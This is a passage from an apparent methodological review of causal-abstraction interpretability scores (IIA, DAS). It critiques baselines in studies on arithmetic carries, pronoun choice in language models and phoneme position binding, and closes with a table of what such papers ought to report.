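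The other column makes that reading doubtful. After supervised fine-tuning, the swap changed other digits in 24 of 64 answers but the target digit in only one. Damage on that scale would probably have changed the target digit more often. The row may count only changes to the predicted digit. If so, the number of wrong changes is unknown and the comparison with 1 in 9 still matters. Even 1 in 9 could be too low. A carry changes a digit by exactly one, so a disturbance that moved the digit up or down by one at random would be right half the time.

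Either way, the result does not support a carry variable that DAS can control, since even the better interval reaches only 23%. Dalton reaches the same conclusion and adds that the failure could come from the choice of location, the optimisation or the hypothesis itself. Scores on the 1,024 training pairs would narrow this down. A high training score would point to overfitting, and a low one would mean the search could not fit even the pairs it was trained on.

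The selection procedure was sound. Dalton tried four layers with two positions each, compared three runs at the chosen layer and position on 256 tuning pairs, and fixed the choice of the best one before the final test. The experiment lacks a baseline that uses a random subspace of the same size, which would be informative because each learned subspace takes up about half of the 4,096 coordinates.

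The difference between the two copies of the model is at most suggestive. If we treat the test sets as independent, a gap at least as wide as one success against eight would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But each score comes from a single selected matrix, so the gap may only reflect a more successful search in the final model.

### Pronouns without a floor

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tests three explanations of how language models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person with a given occupation. A model may reuse the pronoun attached to that person, repeat the latest pronoun in the text, or follow a stereotype about the occupation. The best layers reach an IIA of 0.60 to 1.00 in six models. The paper concludes that all three mechanisms exist, but it gives no baseline to compare these scores with.

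For the stereotype, a swap succeeds if the model gives the pronoun it most often uses for the source's occupation when there is no context. The paper lists this pronoun as "he" for every occupation in OLMo-2-1B, including nurse and secretary, and for almost every occupation in Qwen2.5-7B. Always answering "he" would therefore score 100% in OLMo-2-1B and close to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen2.5-7B's stereotype scores, 0.84 in the layer search and 0.95 to 1.00 after full training, are among the highest in the paper, but they have almost no margin over this floor. OLMo-2-1B's scores of 0.38 to 0.60 are well below it. Neither result is evidence that the model looks up a stereotype for the particular occupation.

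The other two mechanisms have a different problem. In one printed example, the base text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The source pronoun is also "she", so a model passes if the swap has no effect and it simply repeats the latest pronoun. With one such distracting sentence, Llama-3.1-8B picks the right pronoun 51.2% of the time. If all the pairs followed this pattern and every mistake repeated the customer's pronoun, a run without the swap would have an IIA of 0.49. Llama's IIA on this dataset is between 0.58 and 0.68.

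The layer search may also have used few test pairs. Except for OLMo-2-7B's, every score in the table of best layers is a multiple of 0.02, as expected with 50 pairs. If there were 50, Llama's scores of 0.78 and 0.74 would differ by two pairs, and the interval around 0.78 would run from 0.65 to 0.87, without correcting for choosing the best layer on the same pairs.

### Phonemes with rival edits

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports baselines that make its scores much easier to interpret. The network reads a word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds) and repeats it. The researchers edit the network's internal state so that it should repeat the word with one phoneme replaced, such as "ast" instead of "ant".

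An output counts as correct only if it exactly matches the whole predicted sequence. A check confirmed that the unedited network repeats both versions correctly, so a run without edits scores exactly zero. The maximum score is 1.

DAS, which assumes that each position in the word has its own subspace, is compared with two edits that add a vector to the state. In the "onion" edit, the phoneme's position determines the vector's strength. The "spiral" edit also rotates the vector as the position advances.

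| Edit | Target is an invented word | Target is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, one position per variable | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| DAS, two positions per variable | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The scores are means over four rounds of cross-validation, with standard deviations of at most 0.016. The spiral edit's 9-point advantage on invented words is therefore much larger than the variation between rounds. A larger number of parameters does not explain the advantage, since the spiral edit has fewer than the onion edit.

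The ceiling of 1 may be too high for edits of this kind. Momeni and colleagues also fitted edits that treat every position separately, and the best of these scored 0.780 on invented words. The spiral edit scored 0.729 in the same comparison, or 93% of that practical ceiling.

Two further results show how much the set-up affects the scores. When the base and the target are both real words, DAS scores 0.568 or 0.704 in the same network. Starting the spiral edit from different phoneme vectors raises its score from 0.720 to 0.807, an increase nearly as large as the gap between the spiral and onion edits. Momeni and colleagues keep the main comparison fair by using the same starting vectors for both edits. All the results come from one trained network, so they do not show whether the same edit would score higher in another network.

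### What to report with the score

No single margin is large enough for every study. A 5-point margin over a calculated floor can be statistically reliable and still cover only a fifth of the available range. A 40-point margin over a random rotation may disappear when the baseline is an untrained network given the same search. The table lists the information needed to judge a margin and the alternative explanation each item addresses.

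| What the paper should state | Alternative explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| How the researcher chose the pairs, with separate scores for label-changing pairs and the rest | Most swaps pass because nothing should change |
| Scores for the untouched run, the whole-layer swap and a constant answer | The swap does nothing, copies the source's answer or always gives the same answer |
| Task accuracy and how the researcher read the output | The network fails at the task, or the comparison ignores more probable words |
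| Scores for many random subspaces of the same size, with their spread | Any subspace of that size would do as well |
| The same search in an untrained network, with the share of each answer it gives | The search supplies the computation |
| The type of alignment map, with scores on fitted pairs, new pairs and new names or objects | The map has memorised the inputs |
| The score on a control task, and the resulting selectivity | The search can fit arbitrary labels |
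| The score of a rival algorithm on pairs where the two disagree | The network follows the other algorithm |
| How far swaps move activations from natural ones | The swap works through a normally inactive pathway |
| The number of distinct inputs, and an interval from resampling them | The sample happened to be favourable |
| Every layer, position, size and run tried, and which pairs decided the selection | The score is the luckiest of many attempts |
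| The number of separately trained networks | The result is peculiar to one network |
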